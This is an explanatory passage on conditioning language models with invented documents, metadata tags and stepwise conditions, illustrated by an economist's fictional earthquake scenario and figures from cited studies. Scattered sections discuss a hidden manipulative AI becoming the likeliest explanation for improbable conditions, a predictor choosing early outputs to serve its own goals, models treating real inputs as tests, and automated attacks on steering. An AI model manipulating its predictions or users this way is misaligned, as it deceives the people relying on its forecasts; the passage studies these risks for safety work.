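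Suppose, for illustration, that the bulletin and the notice together are 5 times as common in genuine collections as in fiction and exercises, that the trade report adds a factor of 4, given the first two, and that the plain academic title adds a factor of 2.5. Together, the documents then favour genuine text over ordinary rivals by a factor of 50. This changes the odds of genuine text to ordinary rival to imitation from 1 : 999 : 1 to 50 : 999 : 50 and raises the genuine share to about 4.5 per cent. Ordinary rivals are still about twenty times as likely as genuine text. If the trade report merely repeated the company's notice, its factor would fall to about 1, the combined factor to 12.5 and the genuine share to about 1.2 per cent. No experiment has measured these factors, and a model that has seen many users paste invented news into a conversation might well assign much smaller ones.

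### More detail or less

The literature gives conflicting advice about detail. Hubinger and colleagues advise adding observations. To stop a model from taking "The Definitive Alignment Textbook" for an April Fools' joke, they would show that the textbook was online on several days and did not first appear on 1 April. They would also add technical analysis of the textbook by other people, news reports from reliable outlets and signed testimony. They expect enough observations of this kind to solve the problem.

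In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn instead advises leaving details out. He wanted to find out whether Alice, an AI researcher simulated by the model, was secretly hostile, so he described a world in which a hostile AI could seize power openly. In his first version, all of humanity has promised to hand over control to any superhuman AI, which Alice might find suspicious. In the second, only one country's leaders have promised this, in return for help destroying another country. Jermyn deliberately left out their reasons, because every further detail gives Alice another chance to notice that something is wrong, and the model will fill any gap with whatever is most probable.

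Jermyn doesn't follow this rule everywhere. He adds 132 theorems with Alice's proofs to rule out that she is merely an overconfident human. The added detail is worth the risk because an overconfident human could not have proved them.

Whether a detail is worth adding depends on how likely the writer is to get it wrong. Suppose that a detail that fits is 1.2 times as common in genuine documents as in made-up ones, and that a visible contradiction is 100 times as common in made-up ones. Twenty fitting details multiply the odds that the text is genuine by about 38. If one of the twenty contradicts something else, the factor drops to about 0.3, which is worse than adding nothing. A writer who gets each detail wrong 3 per cent of the time has only a 54 per cent chance of producing twenty without a mistake. With five details the chance is 86 per cent, but they multiply the odds by only about 2.5.

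Measured on a logarithmic scale, a detail 1.2 times as common in real reports as in invented ones helps on average only if the risk of a slip is below about 4 per cent. A detail twice as common in real reports helps up to a risk of about 13 per cent. A reporter's surname is equally common in both, so it never helps by this measure. The economist includes one only where readers would expect it, because a missing byline would also look wrong.

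Hubinger and colleagues are therefore right about evidence from a new source, which can distinguish a real event from a novel at little risk if the writer checks it against her notes. Jermyn is right about causes and motives. An explanation of why the company rebuilt slowly would not make the notice look more genuine, and it could contradict what the model has learned about construction times or Taiwanese law. It would also narrow the condition, which Lucassen and Hubinger advise against. Jermyn's advice matters even more when a simulated character has a reason to look for slips, as Alice does. The economist does best with several short documents, each containing what its genre requires and nothing that explains the story.

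### How manufactured documents give themselves away

Contradictions are the easiest failure to understand and correct. If the bulletin puts the earthquake at 03:12, the company cannot thank its day shift for evacuating calmly. An earthquake 150 kilometres underground would not easily explain a two-year halt, because shaking from that depth is usually much weaker at the surface. If the trade report gives the halted plants' shipments for the following spring, it contradicts the reported halt.

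A contradiction doesn't always lead the model to predict fiction. Hubinger and colleagues propose testing this by changing the number of spatial dimensions to seven in a passage from an electromagnetism textbook. The model might continue with science fiction, work out the physics correctly in seven dimensions, or ignore the change and reproduce the original textbook. The economist should watch for the last result too, since a model that treats her earthquake as a mistake would write a review of an industry in which the plants never stopped.

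Documents can also fit the user's purpose too neatly. In a weak set, every author mentions the earthquake, the halt and its exact length, and every quotation bears on the economist's question. Real authors have other concerns, so her company also reassures shareholders about the dividend. Jermyn's first version for Alice had this fault, because people rarely surrender to a new power unconditionally. He made it more believable by having the offer come from leaders desperate enough to make it.

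A document written in an AI's style suggests deliberate imitation. Hubinger and colleagues had another GPT-3.5 model write an essay headed "The future of AI", and it ended the essay with "This article was written by an AI writer." When they asked for the author at the start of the essay instead, the model gave the name Sophia. They suspect that the model had inferred from its own text that the author was an AI, but they acknowledge that its training as an assistant or the unusual position of a byline at the end might also have produced the line.

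If a model attributes the prompt to itself, its prediction becomes almost meaningless, because whatever it writes next is a correct forecast of what it would write. An economist therefore takes a risk if she has a chatbot draft her documents, and even having it polish documents she wrote herself may not be safe. Earlier work that Lai reviews found that automatic fake-news detectors misclassified genuine news after a language model had paraphrased it. The economist can lower the risk by adapting bulletins and notices that people wrote after real earthquakes.

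### Filters and things that nobody can forge

Hubinger and colleagues suggest using a second model as a filter that judges whether each document is real, and keeping only the documents it accepts. The filter has to be accurate, and as good as the main model at telling real texts from prompts. Suppose that 1 in 100 drafts would convince the main model, and that the filter accepts 90 per cent of those but also 5 per cent of the rest. About 15 per cent of the accepted drafts would then convince the main model, which is a large improvement on 1 per cent, but most would still fail. The filter should also read the whole set together, because it cannot find a contradiction between the bulletin and the notice if it reads each one alone.

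They describe a different use of a second model that avoids writing documents. The user would condition the predictor on the second model classifying a picture as containing a dog, without supplying the picture, so the predictor would have no picture to find inconsistencies in. But an ordinary prompt cannot impose such a condition, so this proposal is of little immediate use to the economist.

When something would be impossible to fake, the user can leave it out and keep some of the benefit by reporting that others have checked it. To present Alice as superhuman, Jermyn would report that she had solved 47 open problems, and that three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers had confirmed the solutions, without including any of the proofs. Someone in the simulated world could have deceived the checkers, so he would begin by asking Alice for some of the proofs and checking them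 himself.

Hubinger and colleagues doubt that any of this would reliably fool a very strong model, because some things are easier to check than to make. Their example is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Anyone who had the primes could confirm them with one multiplication, but nobody has published them. The world may contain many less obvious things of this kind, and a user can hardly be sure of having left them all out. For the same reason, they expect spotting a fake to be easier than producing a convincing one. They add that the opposite may hold for some kinds of problem, citing a 2022 post by John Wentworth which argues that checking is not generally easier than making.

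The objection applies less to an earthquake bulletin, where a reader can check little beyond whether a few numbers agree, than to a long magazine feature with a dozen interviews and a history of the company. The economist can therefore reduce the problem by keeping to short, formulaic genres. Lucassen and Hubinger left open whether a superhuman model would recognise manufactured documents however much work went into them.

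### When the model takes the text for a prompt

Hubinger and colleagues therefore put more hope in a model that may recognise the prompt and still predict what would follow if the documents were real. They consider this quite plausible but uncertain, because it depends on whether training happens to teach the model to do this. Even a faithful predictor could go wrong if its training data contains collections of prompts, since the economist's four texts might be most likely to appear together in one of those collections. The remedies are to add evidence against that explanation, such as the archive setting, or to have the developer remove prompts from the training data.

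Assistant models often recognise that a premise comes from the prompt and use it anyway. Sutradhar and Roger also gave their tagged facts to a small Qwen model that had no special training. In one test, the model acted on the fact in 30 per cent of its answers, but it did so without naming the prompt as its source in only 8 per cent. This test used bare statements, and documents might do better. The economist can look for the same sign in her own result. If the review refers to "the documents provided", the model has written it for a user who supplied them, and a real reviewer would have had no such user.

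## Adding dates, addresses and other metadata

The economist's four texts still lack publication dates, web addresses and bylines. Nearly every genuine document comes with such metadata, and she can easily add it. How much it helps depends on how developers trained the model. If they trained it on plain text, a date or an address in the prompt is one more line that a novelist could have typed. Some developers also put a tag in front of each training document to name its source. A model trained this way learns to associate each tag with its source, so a user can select a source by writing its tag.

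### A date typed into the prompt

A date typed into the prompt can change the year a model names without changing how it writes. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured the year a model treats as current in two ways. They asked the model directly, and they had it continue phrases such as "In 2027 there" to find the year at which it switched from preferring "was" to preferring "is" or "will".

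They then put a target year, anywhere from 1900 to 2250, into the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. A small model they had trained to read such prompts named the target year in 94.6 per cent of cases, but its verbs changed tense at that year in only 1.7 per cent. The largest Qwen3.5 model they tested named the right year every time and changed tense correctly for 53.3 per cent of the years. No other model passed 40 per cent on tense.

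The economist therefore risks getting a review dated 2030 that describes 2028 as the future. The risk may be smaller with a set of dated documents than with the single line that van Adrichem and colleagues used, because the documents' verb tenses also show what is past.

### The sum over sources

A formula shows why a trained tag can do more. Suppose the training text came from several sources, such as an encyclopaedia, a discussion site and a publisher of thrillers. The model cannot observe which source *f* produced the text in its prompt, so its probability for the next token is an average over all of them:

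p(next token | text) = Σ_f p(next token | text, f) × p(f | text)

The first factor is the probability that source *f* would continue the text with this token. The second is the probability that the text came from *f*. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit in *Steerable by Design*. They point out that whoever writes the text controls the second factor. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can shift the prediction towards Reddit.

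Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.2 that the economist's prompt comes from an academic journal and 0.8 that it comes from a thriller. The next word would be "We" 10 per cent of the time in a journal and 1 per cent of the time in a thriller. The model's probability for "We" is then 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.028.

If the model receives the source as an input, the sum disappears and only the first factor remains:

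p(next token | text, f)

When the source is fixed as the journal, the probability of "We" is 0.10. Later sentences that sound like a thriller can't make the thriller a possible source again, because the model no longer infers the source from the text. An address typed into the prompt of an untagged model is part of the text, so it can raise the journal's share above 0.2, but the model still sums over the possible sources.

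Even when the source is known, the earthquake may not have happened. A real journal can print a scenario exercise or an April Fools' article, and the model still has to account for those possibilities. A tag is also only an observation, as Hubinger and colleagues note, and someone could have faked it or attached it by mistake.

### Tags at random points in the training text

Hubinger and colleagues proposed training on text tagged with its date and web address. They credit the version they consider best to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. In that version, developers insert the tags at random points in each document, probably with the date and address in random order, and begin every tag with the same special marker.

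This placement lets a user read tags as well as write them. If the economist adds the opening marker after her trade report, the model predicts the most likely date and address. If the address were on a fiction site, she would know that the model had inferred that source. Because the order is random, she can also supply the date and ask only for the address, or the other way round.

Tags with a date and an address would let a user ask for a post on a particular research forum, which makes it much less likely that the text is a parody on some other website. Tags also make it less likely that the text is a prompt, though Hubinger and colleagues don't consider this defence foolproof, since a model may know that people write prompts with invented tags.

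Their main advice to developers is never to train on false tags, and to make this commitment as obvious to the model as possible. False tags in a prompt should do no harm if the model has learned to predict only its training data. But a model that has learned to predict any text resembling its training data would also take prompts into account, and might then expect false tags in them.

Accidental mislabelling also weakens metadata, because a model that assigns some probability to it will give each tag less weight. Suppose that 9 in 10 genuine reviews carry the address of an established journal, and that mislabelling gives such an address to 1 in 50 novels and exercises. The tag then favours a genuine review by a factor of 0.9 / 0.02, or 45. If mislabelling affected only 1 in 1,000, the factor would be 900. Hubinger and colleagues again suggest adding observations that point to the same source.

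### What web addresses do in pretraining

Developers have since tried tags at scale, mainly to make training more efficient. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web domain before its text for the first 90 per cent of training, then left it out for the last 10 per cent so that the model would also work without tags. On ten standard tests, their 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

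Users could also steer the model with the tags. With no worked examples and no address in the prompt, the tagged model answered 54.7 per cent of commonsense questions correctly. It answered 60.9 per cent correctly when the prompt included the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6 per cent when it included that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

The address does not have to exist. Gao and colleagues chose an address to suit each of the ten tests, including an invented one that reads "fact quiz master". The tagged model's average rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while the ordinary model's rose from 55.7 to 55.8. These are small differences from single training runs, but they fit the formula, because the address was just more text to the ordinary model. In another test, however, starting from Wikipedia's address made the ordinary model's output less toxic, though the effect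 on the tagged model was stronger.

In another experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string. The model trained on these strings also averaged 56.7, so the gain in training efficiency came from grouping documents by source, not from the words in the address. An invented address can work only through its words, because no document in the training data had that address. The economist would therefore do better with the address of a journal in the training data, because the model can then use everything it learned from that journal.

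*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) tested three kinds of tag: the full web address, a score for educational quality, and a label for topic and format. The models had 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. Only the address sped up training. The model trained with it needed 60 billion tokens to match the score that a model without tags reached at 100 billion. Adding a quality score to the address made the model slightly worse than one without tags, which Fan and colleagues attribute to conflicting signals. They could not reproduce the benefit of leaving tags out at the end of training, possibly because they used different data, models and tests.

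Topic and format labels were still useful for steering. The average score of the model trained with such labels rose from 46.7 to 47.5 when the prompt included a label that suited the test. Fan and colleagues also strengthened a label's influence by comparing the model's scores for each possible next token with and without the label, then multiplying the difference by 1.5. The adjusted scores no longer reflect the model's probability estimates, so this method suits an economist who wants the style of a review better than one who wants a forecast.

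*Beyond URLs*, a 2025 follow-up by Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, traced the weak results to coarse labels. Quality scores with an extra digit sped up training as much as web addresses did, and freely worded topic labels helped about half as much. Giving the model both the address and the finer quality score brought no further gain by the end of training. The study also found that the end of a web address often summarizes the page and so gives away part of the text. So if the economist writes out a full address for her trade report, the last words of the address have to fit the report.

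At least one large released model was trained with tags of this kind. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes putting a readable line in front of each training example with its content type, language, domain and source. The developers first trained the model to predict this line together with the text, and later to predict the text alone. The fields they list don't include a date, which the economist needs most.

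### Weaker inference from short prompts

A model trained with tags can perform worse when the user leaves the tag out. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied this with artificial strings. Five levels of rules generated each string, and each level had two possible rule sets, making 32 grammars. A tag listed which sets had produced the string. Half of the training strings had tags, and the other half had blanks in their place. After training, the researchers gave each model the start of a string without a tag and checked whether it could finish the string grammatically.

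| Symbols in the prompt | Trained without tags | Trained with full tags |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 82% |

With five symbols, a classifier reading the tagged model's internal activity identified the grammar no better than chance. With 50 or 100 symbols, it did almost as well as on the untagged model. The two models had practically the same average error in predicting the next symbol, so the usual measure of training would not have revealed the problem.

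Tags make the formula's first factor easier to learn because they identify the source the model is imitating, but they give the model less practice at the second factor, working out the source from the text. Higuchi and colleagues explain their results with the same kind of sum. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found something similar in real text, where training with addresses improved scores when the prompt contained five worked examples but not when it contained none.

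This matters for the economist because her documents are short. A model that learned from tagged text might be worse than an ordinary model at recognising an untagged earthquake bulletin. She should supply the tag whenever the model has learned to use one. The design that Hubinger and colleagues proposed might avoid the problem, since a model that has to predict its own tags in the middle of documents keeps training on the second factor. *Beyond URLs* gives this some support, because it found that training also sped up when certain tags came after the text and the model had to predict them.

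### A channel that the text cannot change

A tag in the prompt is part of the same token stream as the rest of the text, so later text can still contradict it. Castillo and colleagues built Mancelle-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that receives its description of the source through a separate channel. One part of the network processes a list of features that the coming passage should or should not have, and the part that generates the text can use this list but cannot change it.

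The features came from another model's internal activity, which the researchers sorted into 844 units with plain descriptions. During training, the model received each passage along with its actual features. The researchers also spliced unrelated passages together, so that the preceding text didn't help much in predicting the next passage and the model had to rely on those features.

The researchers tested the channel by steering replies towards a concept and then letting an automated attacker add text to the prompt to remove it. Mancelle-3B kept 92 per cent of its original score for the concept when the researchers fitted the signal from examples, and 88 per cent when they derived it from a one-sentence description. Two other openly available models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, received the concept through an ordinary prompt and kept 26 and 19 per cent respectively.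 Mancelle-3B still kept 81 per cent against an attacker that had access to its inner workings and could add optimised numerical inputs to the prompt.

The protection applies only while the user sets the channel. Otherwise Mancelle-3B predicts the next passage's features from the text so far, which restores the second factor. The model also did somewhat worse on general tests than an ordinary model of similar size. The experiment measured whether a concept appeared in the replies, not whether the model took an event to be real. The economist could use the channel to keep the review from drifting into a thriller, but that would not show that the model had accepted the earthquake as real.

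### Learning which sources to trust

Metadata would help more if models gave more weight to claims from sources that had proved accurate. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether models learn to do this during training. The researchers further trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on statements that gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two meaningless strings. After one string, the statement always agreed with a set of questions and answers about the alias, and after the other it never did.

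In a second stage, the model read statements about new aliases with the same two strings but no questions and answers. It then answered questions about the new aliases better when their statements had carried the reliable string. The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions. It was larger in bigger models and when the string was a more dependable sign of accuracy. This last result supports the advice against false tags, since every false tag in training makes the tags less dependable.

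Krasheninnikov and colleagues found one exception, which they could not explain. When they asked the model directly whom an alias stood for, it did better on statements with a new string than on those with the reliable one. When they combined the two stages into one, however, the model did better with the reliable string.

The experiment also concerns what a model learns during training, whereas the economist puts the documents in a prompt. The Qwen models in *What Counts as Evidence?* almost always identified the more accurate source in their prompt but gave its reports little extra weight. An address from a respected journal may therefore help the model predict the right kind of text without making it much more confident that the halt occurred.

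### Making the details agree

Metadata adds facts that have to be consistent with one another and with the documents. The economist begins with a timeline. The dates here are invented, like the rest of her example.

| Document | Date | What the date has to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake bulletin | 9 June 2027, 03:16 | The earthquake struck at 03:12 |
| Notice to shareholders | 11 June 2027 | The company announced its dividend in March |
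| Trade report | 5 October 2029 | Plants restarted in June 2029, and advanced chips take about three months to make |
| Review | February 2030 | Authors and referees need some months after the restart |

If she dated the trade report July 2029, a little over two years after the disaster, the first new chips could not yet have left the plants. If the notice says the earthquake struck early on a Wednesday, the earthquake's date must be a Wednesday, as 9 June 2027 is. The season matters too. If she had chosen early February 2027, a genuine notice would probably have mentioned the Lunar New Year holiday.

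Scheduled future events also constrain the documents. Taiwan's next presidential election is due in January 2028, so a review that describes government policy during the halt can't assume that the same president was in office throughout. The outlet should suit the subject. A reader would expect monthly chip prices in a trade journal, not a local newspaper. The byline should belong to someone who plausibly covers the industry, but it needs the least effort, because *Brand-as-Memory* found that the outlet's name and domain matter more than the author.

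As with other details, a mistake in the metadata hurts a document's believability more than a correct entry helps it. For example, a web address that contains the year and month only repeats the date above the article, and the two may not match. The economist therefore includes only the metadata that an archive would normally show, and fills it in from her timeline.

### Dates after the training cutoff

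All four dates fall after the training cutoff of any model available today. In an early test of how a model treats such dates, Hubinger and colleagues asked text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model, to judge whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic, and varied the dates. The model often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, even when nothing in the text pointed to a particular year.

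Its judgements were erratic, however. It could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July and one about Democrats' success in midterm elections in an odd-numbered year, when the United States holds none. Hubinger and colleagues had only weak confidence that the model treated text about the future as fiction.

Recent models can be too suspicious of dates. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a February 2026 forum post, shows Gemini 3.0 Pro reasoning that real news from that year was satire, a simulation or a test. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, from November 2025, reports that Gemini 3 mistook the true date in its system prompt for a fictional future.

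The economist could avoid the problem by dating the earthquake before the cutoff, but her documents would then contradict training data that shows the plants running normally. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could train a model on documents in date order, so that each new document comes from the model's future. They caution that these steps forward in time might be too short to teach the model to predict years ahead.

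### The factor of 10

Suppose, for illustration, that a full and consistent set of dates, addresses and bylines is ten times as common in genuine collections as in fiction and exercises that contain similar documents, and that imitators would copy it too. The ratio of genuine text to fiction and exercises to imitations then goes from 50 : 999 : 50 to 500 : 999 : 500, and the genuine share rises from 4.5 to 25 per cent. If the model treated the future dates as evidence against the documents and the factor fell from 10 to 2, the genuine share would be only about 8 per cent.

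These figures apply to a model that was not trained with tags. Training with tags could raise the limit that imitations set on the genuine share. The software that collects web pages records each page's address, so a forged review in the training data carries the forger's address, not the journal's. If the tag favoured genuine reviews by a factor of 45 over both ordinary rivals and imitations, the odds would be 2,250 : 999 : 50 and the genuine share about 68 per cent. This holds only if the model treats the tag as a record made by the collecting software. If the model considers that a user may have typed the tag, the tag is weaker evidence, because an imitator could have typed it too.

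## Reaching a surprising state through intermediate steps

The economist's prompt now has four dated documents, with a gap of more than two years in the middle. In June 2027 the company announces that production has stopped, and in October 2029 a trade journalist mentions the two-year halt in passing, as common knowledge. The economist could fill the gap with intermediate conditions, which are less surprising states between the present world and the one she wants. For example, an earthquake is easier to believe than a two-year halt, and a long halt is easier to believe once an earthquake has left the plants in ruins.

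### The chain rule

The chain rule of probability gives the probability that several events all happen. It multiplies their probabilities together, and each probability assumes that the events before it have already happened. For illustration, suppose the model gives a severe earthquake in the period a probability of 0.02, serious damage to the plants given the earthquake 0.5, and a two-year halt given the damage 0.1. Then

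P(earthquake, damage and halt) = 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.001

This is the economist's original 1 in 1,000. The three events together are just as probable whether a prompt asserts them all in one sentence or introduces them one at a time, so an ideal predictor reaches the same state either way.

The odds of a hidden AI change in the same way, since each condition multiplies them by one over its probability. If they start at 1 to 10,000, the earthquake raises them to 1 to 200, the damage to 1 to 100 and the halt to 1 to 10. Going straight to the halt also gives 1 to 10, so splitting the condition into steps that each look mild does not lower the final odds.

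### What the steps can add

Intermediate steps help when they bring evidence that the prompt lacked. A real two-year halt would produce many routine records. Suppose the economist adds an inspection notice from August 2027, a machine supplier's statement from spring 2028 about late deliveries, and a phone maker's profit warning from that autumn. Perhaps 80 per cent of genuine archives containing her other documents would also contain records like these, but only 20 per cent of novels and exercises containing those documents would, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. Imitations would include such records as often as genuine archives, so the odds of genuine text to novels and exercises to imitations go from 500 : 999 : 500 to 2,000 : 999 : 2,000, and the genuine share rises from 25 to 40 per cent.

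The added records make the whole text less probable under every explanation, as any added text does. They help because they lower its probability less if the halt is real than if it is not. They also add little support for manipulation by a hidden AI. If 80 per cent of natural histories would produce such records, requiring them raises the odds of manipulation by a factor of at most 1.25.

The order of the records can also help. Suppose the prompt opened with the halt and explained it later. The economist earlier estimated that a halt from any cause has a probability of 1 in 200, so only a fifth of such halts would come from an earthquake. The joint probability is again 0.005 × 0.2, or 0.001. But until the model reaches the earthquake, it would favor another explanation, probably a blockade. An ideal predictor would drop that explanation as soon as it read the bulletin. A model that gives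 too much weight to what it reads first might still give the blockade some weight, and the review would then drift towards sanctions and shipping insurance. Putting causes before effects avoids this.

Working in steps can also reveal a more likely route. Suppose the economist's draft blames the long halt on a strike by construction workers, and this history has a probability of 0.0001. She stops the prompt after the damage, samples some continuations and finds that most of the long closures follow a power grid failure. If such a failure has a probability of 0.25 given the damage, and a two-year halt then has a probability of 0.3, this route has a probability of 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.00075, which is 7.5 times that of the strike route. Leaving the cause open would be even more likely, but a supplier's statement about delays usually gives a reason, so she may as well use the most probable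 one.

Finally, a user who proceeds in steps can stop early. Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing conditions from most to least probable, measuring the output at each, and stopping when it no longer improves. They have research ability in mind, where asking for better work than the model can produce makes the model more likely to predict an AI author but doesn't improve the work. The economist's list might run from a three-month halt to a two-year one. If the review of a one-year halt already answers her question about recovery, she has no reason to go on.

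### Jermyn's gradual procedure

Jermyn developed the idea of gradual steps for a much more ambitious purpose, obtaining thousands of years of alignment research. He assumed that a real model could handle unusual futures but not altered pasts. A model asked for a history without the industrial revolution, for example, might still include aeroplanes, because its training data is full of them. He therefore placed every condition after the end of the training data.

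Jermyn's procedure begins by making powerful AI unlikely. One mild condition would be a US ban on exporting AI chip designs. Most of these chips are designed in the United States and manufactured abroad, so the ban would set production back by a few years while new factories were built. The user then looks for a path from that delay to a civilisation that doesn't want to build such AI at all. Jermyn's example is a new religion that sees dignity only in the products of human work. He advises starting with very mild conditions and exploring perhaps a month at a time, in search of a path that is likely and entirely human. The long period of research would begin only after that.

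Jermyn insists on this order. If the user starts with a series of unlikely and closely related changes in human values, the most probable explanation is that an AI is manipulating people. Jermyn's advice concerns the order in which the events happen. The chain rule shows only that the order in which the user states them is irrelevant. A chip ban reduces the chance that an AI exists to start the religion only if the ban comes first.

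Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of a manipulative AI appearing within five years are 1 to 100 in an ordinary world and 1 to 1,000 after a ban, counting the improbability of the ban itself. If the religion has a 1 in 100 probability of arising naturally, conditioning on it raises the odds to 1 to 1 without the ban and 1 to 10 with it. The economist's earthquake would have much the same effect as the ban, so a user who wanted to add something stranger to her world should date it after the halt begins.

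Selecting continuations one month at a time still lowers the history's natural probability. If the user accepts whatever the model writes next, the odds of manipulation stay the same on average. If she keeps only the continuations that lead where she wants, she is conditioning on them, even though she has written nothing herself. Suppose half the continuations are acceptable each month. After a year, the history has a natural probability of 1 in 4,096, and in the fourteenth month it falls below a floor of 1 in 10,000. A careful user would therefore keep a running product of the fractions she accepts.

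One reader doubted that a model able to predict a thousand years of history would arrive before a dangerous AI did. Jermyn wasn't sure either. He hoped the main obstacle was computing power, and that a clever model could take shortcuts, so that predicting twice as much history would take less than twice the computing power.

### Feeding outputs back in

Jermyn also considered a shortcut for research that needs many consecutive years. A user would ask for research from five years ahead, present it in a new prompt as existing today, and ask for the next five years. Repeating this would yield decades of work, while each run would cover only five years in which a dangerous AI could appear.

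He rejected the shortcut because the same research is much less likely to appear today than within five years. Suppose a field has an even chance of reaching certain results within five years, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance that they appear complete this morning. If the prior odds of manipulation are 1 to 10,000, a hidden AI is ten times as likely as a natural explanation for the results appearing this morning. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about a year of research that appears overnight.

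Each further round makes the starting point less probable, since the next prompt has to account for ten years of work and the one after that for fifteen. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* lists how to chain such runs safely as an open question. Hubinger and colleagues note that the improbability can't grow forever, because the model will eventually predict, correctly, that a predictor like itself wrote the research. They still consider this dangerous, because its predictions may not assume that such a predictor is safe.

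If a chatbot drafts the economist's documents, the model may recognise the text as its own, even when the content is ordinary. All generated text carries some of this risk, because a model always reads back the tokens it has just produced. This does no harm as long as the model is better at writing realistic text than at detecting its own. Hubinger and colleagues add that a model with its own goals might choose its early outputs to make the later ones easier to predict.

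The economist therefore shouldn't have the model write the 2027 inspection notice and then paste it into the prompt for the review. It is safer to read an earlier output and use it to decide what to ask next. Jermyn suggests prompting for a post dated five years ahead in which a researcher describes what the field should have worked on. The user can then direct the next run towards that topic without pretending that the post exists today. Similarly, the economist might learn from one run that the power grid matters and then write her own records about it.

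### Running parts in parallel

Hubinger and colleagues propose dividing the work into parts and predicting each part in a separate run, with its own fairly likely condition. No run contains another's output, so the improbability doesn't build up. The user can also ask for text in which researchers describe a promising way to divide the problem, so she doesn't have to work out the whole division herself. The method doesn't help when each result depends on the one before.

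Repeated sampling can increase the risk of drawing a run from a manipulated world. If each run independently has a 1 in 100 chance of coming from one, the chance that at least one of ten runs does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. If the runs are fully correlated, the risk stays at 1 per cent.

Lucassen and Hubinger expect this correlation to be substantial, since a model trained on the internet should be less uncertain about the state of the world than its users are. But a manipulator could reduce the correlation by keeping evidence of itself off the internet. The model would then be unsure whether the manipulator exists, so only some runs would contain it, and a user who made many runs would probably encounter it. Hubinger and colleagues consider comparing similar runs and taking a majority vote, which works only if a single manipulated answer can do no damage by itself.

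The economist could split her review into parallel runs on phones, cars and data centres. All of them would start from the same documents, so none would need a less likely condition than before. But the results might conflict, because the model would fill in the gaps separately in each run. The plants might restart all at once in one run and over eight months in another. The intermediate records reduce these conflicts by fixing more of the history in advance.

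### A plan in two steps

A user who wants a plan to succeed, and not just a text about it, can also carry out part of the plan in reality. Lucassen and Hubinger compare the options for a plan with an easy step that succeeds with probability 0.9 and a hard step that succeeds with probability 0.1. Let *n* be the probability that a run with no conditions comes from an unmanipulated world. If a step succeeds naturally with probability *x*, a run conditioned on its success comes from an unmanipulated world with probability

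*nx* / (*nx* + 1 − *n*)

The 1 − *n* in the denominator is not multiplied by *x* because a manipulator is assumed to meet any condition. With *n* at 0.99, conditioning on both steps at once gives 0.0891 / (0.0891 + 0.01), or 0.899. The table gives the probability of overall success for each approach.

| Approach | *n* = 0.99 | *n* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict both steps in one run | 0.899 | 0.083 |
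| Predict each step in its own run | 0.898 | 0.043 |
| Carry out the easy step, predict the hard one | 0.817 | 0.082 |
| Predict the easy step, carry out the hard one | 0.099 | 0.047 |
| Carry out both steps | 0.090 | 0.090 |

When manipulation is unlikely, prediction raises a plan's chance of success from 9 per cent to almost 90 per cent. When manipulation is as likely as not, carrying out the plan is best. Using a single run for both steps is always better than predicting one and carrying out the other. Lucassen and Hubinger found this odd, because it means that a user should ask for the solution to the whole problem even if she could solve part of it herself.

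One run and two nearly tie at *n* = 0.99 only because of the particular numbers used. A joint run multiplies the odds of manipulation by 1/0.09, or about 11.1. Two separate runs multiply them by 1/0.9 and 1/0.1, which add up to the same 11.1. With two hard steps of 0.1 each, the joint run multiplies the odds by 100, and the separate runs by 10 each. The formulas then give 0.497 for one run and 0.825 for two. So splitting a plan between runs helps if both parts are difficult, because each run starts again from the original odds.

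This doesn't contradict the chain rule, since the two steps never have to be true in the same predicted world. The economist can't separate her steps this way because she needs the earthquake, the damage and the halt in one history. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent and have fixed probabilities, that a manipulated run always ruins the plan, and that a natural run always gives a usable result. Few real plans would meet all these assumptions.

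### Whether order matters to real models

The argument so far has assumed an ideal predictor, for which the order of evidence matters only if the order is itself informative. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested an early generation of models against this ideal. In one experiment, they showed each model 50 yes-or-no results from a process with a fixed probability, such as 0.3, and had it generate further results one at a time. The model's own outputs contain no new information about the process, so its predictions should stay the same on average as the sequence grows, which statisticians call the martingale property.

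Most models passed when they generated 25 more results, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 results they strayed more often. In a similar test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, all but GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short texts about symptoms and disease. Falck and colleagues point out that a model that departs from Bayesian inference in 1 per cent of its steps has a 22 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 25 steps and a 63 per cent chance in 100. A model writing a history month by month is therefore more likely to stray in a long history than in a short one.

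The drift does not always continue. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same commonsense question repeatedly, with all its previous answers in its context. Its probabilities shifted noticeably over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of the early shift. A stable average is necessary for coherent inference but doesn't prove it. Repeating an answer to a quiz question is also very different from writing a history of the chip industry.

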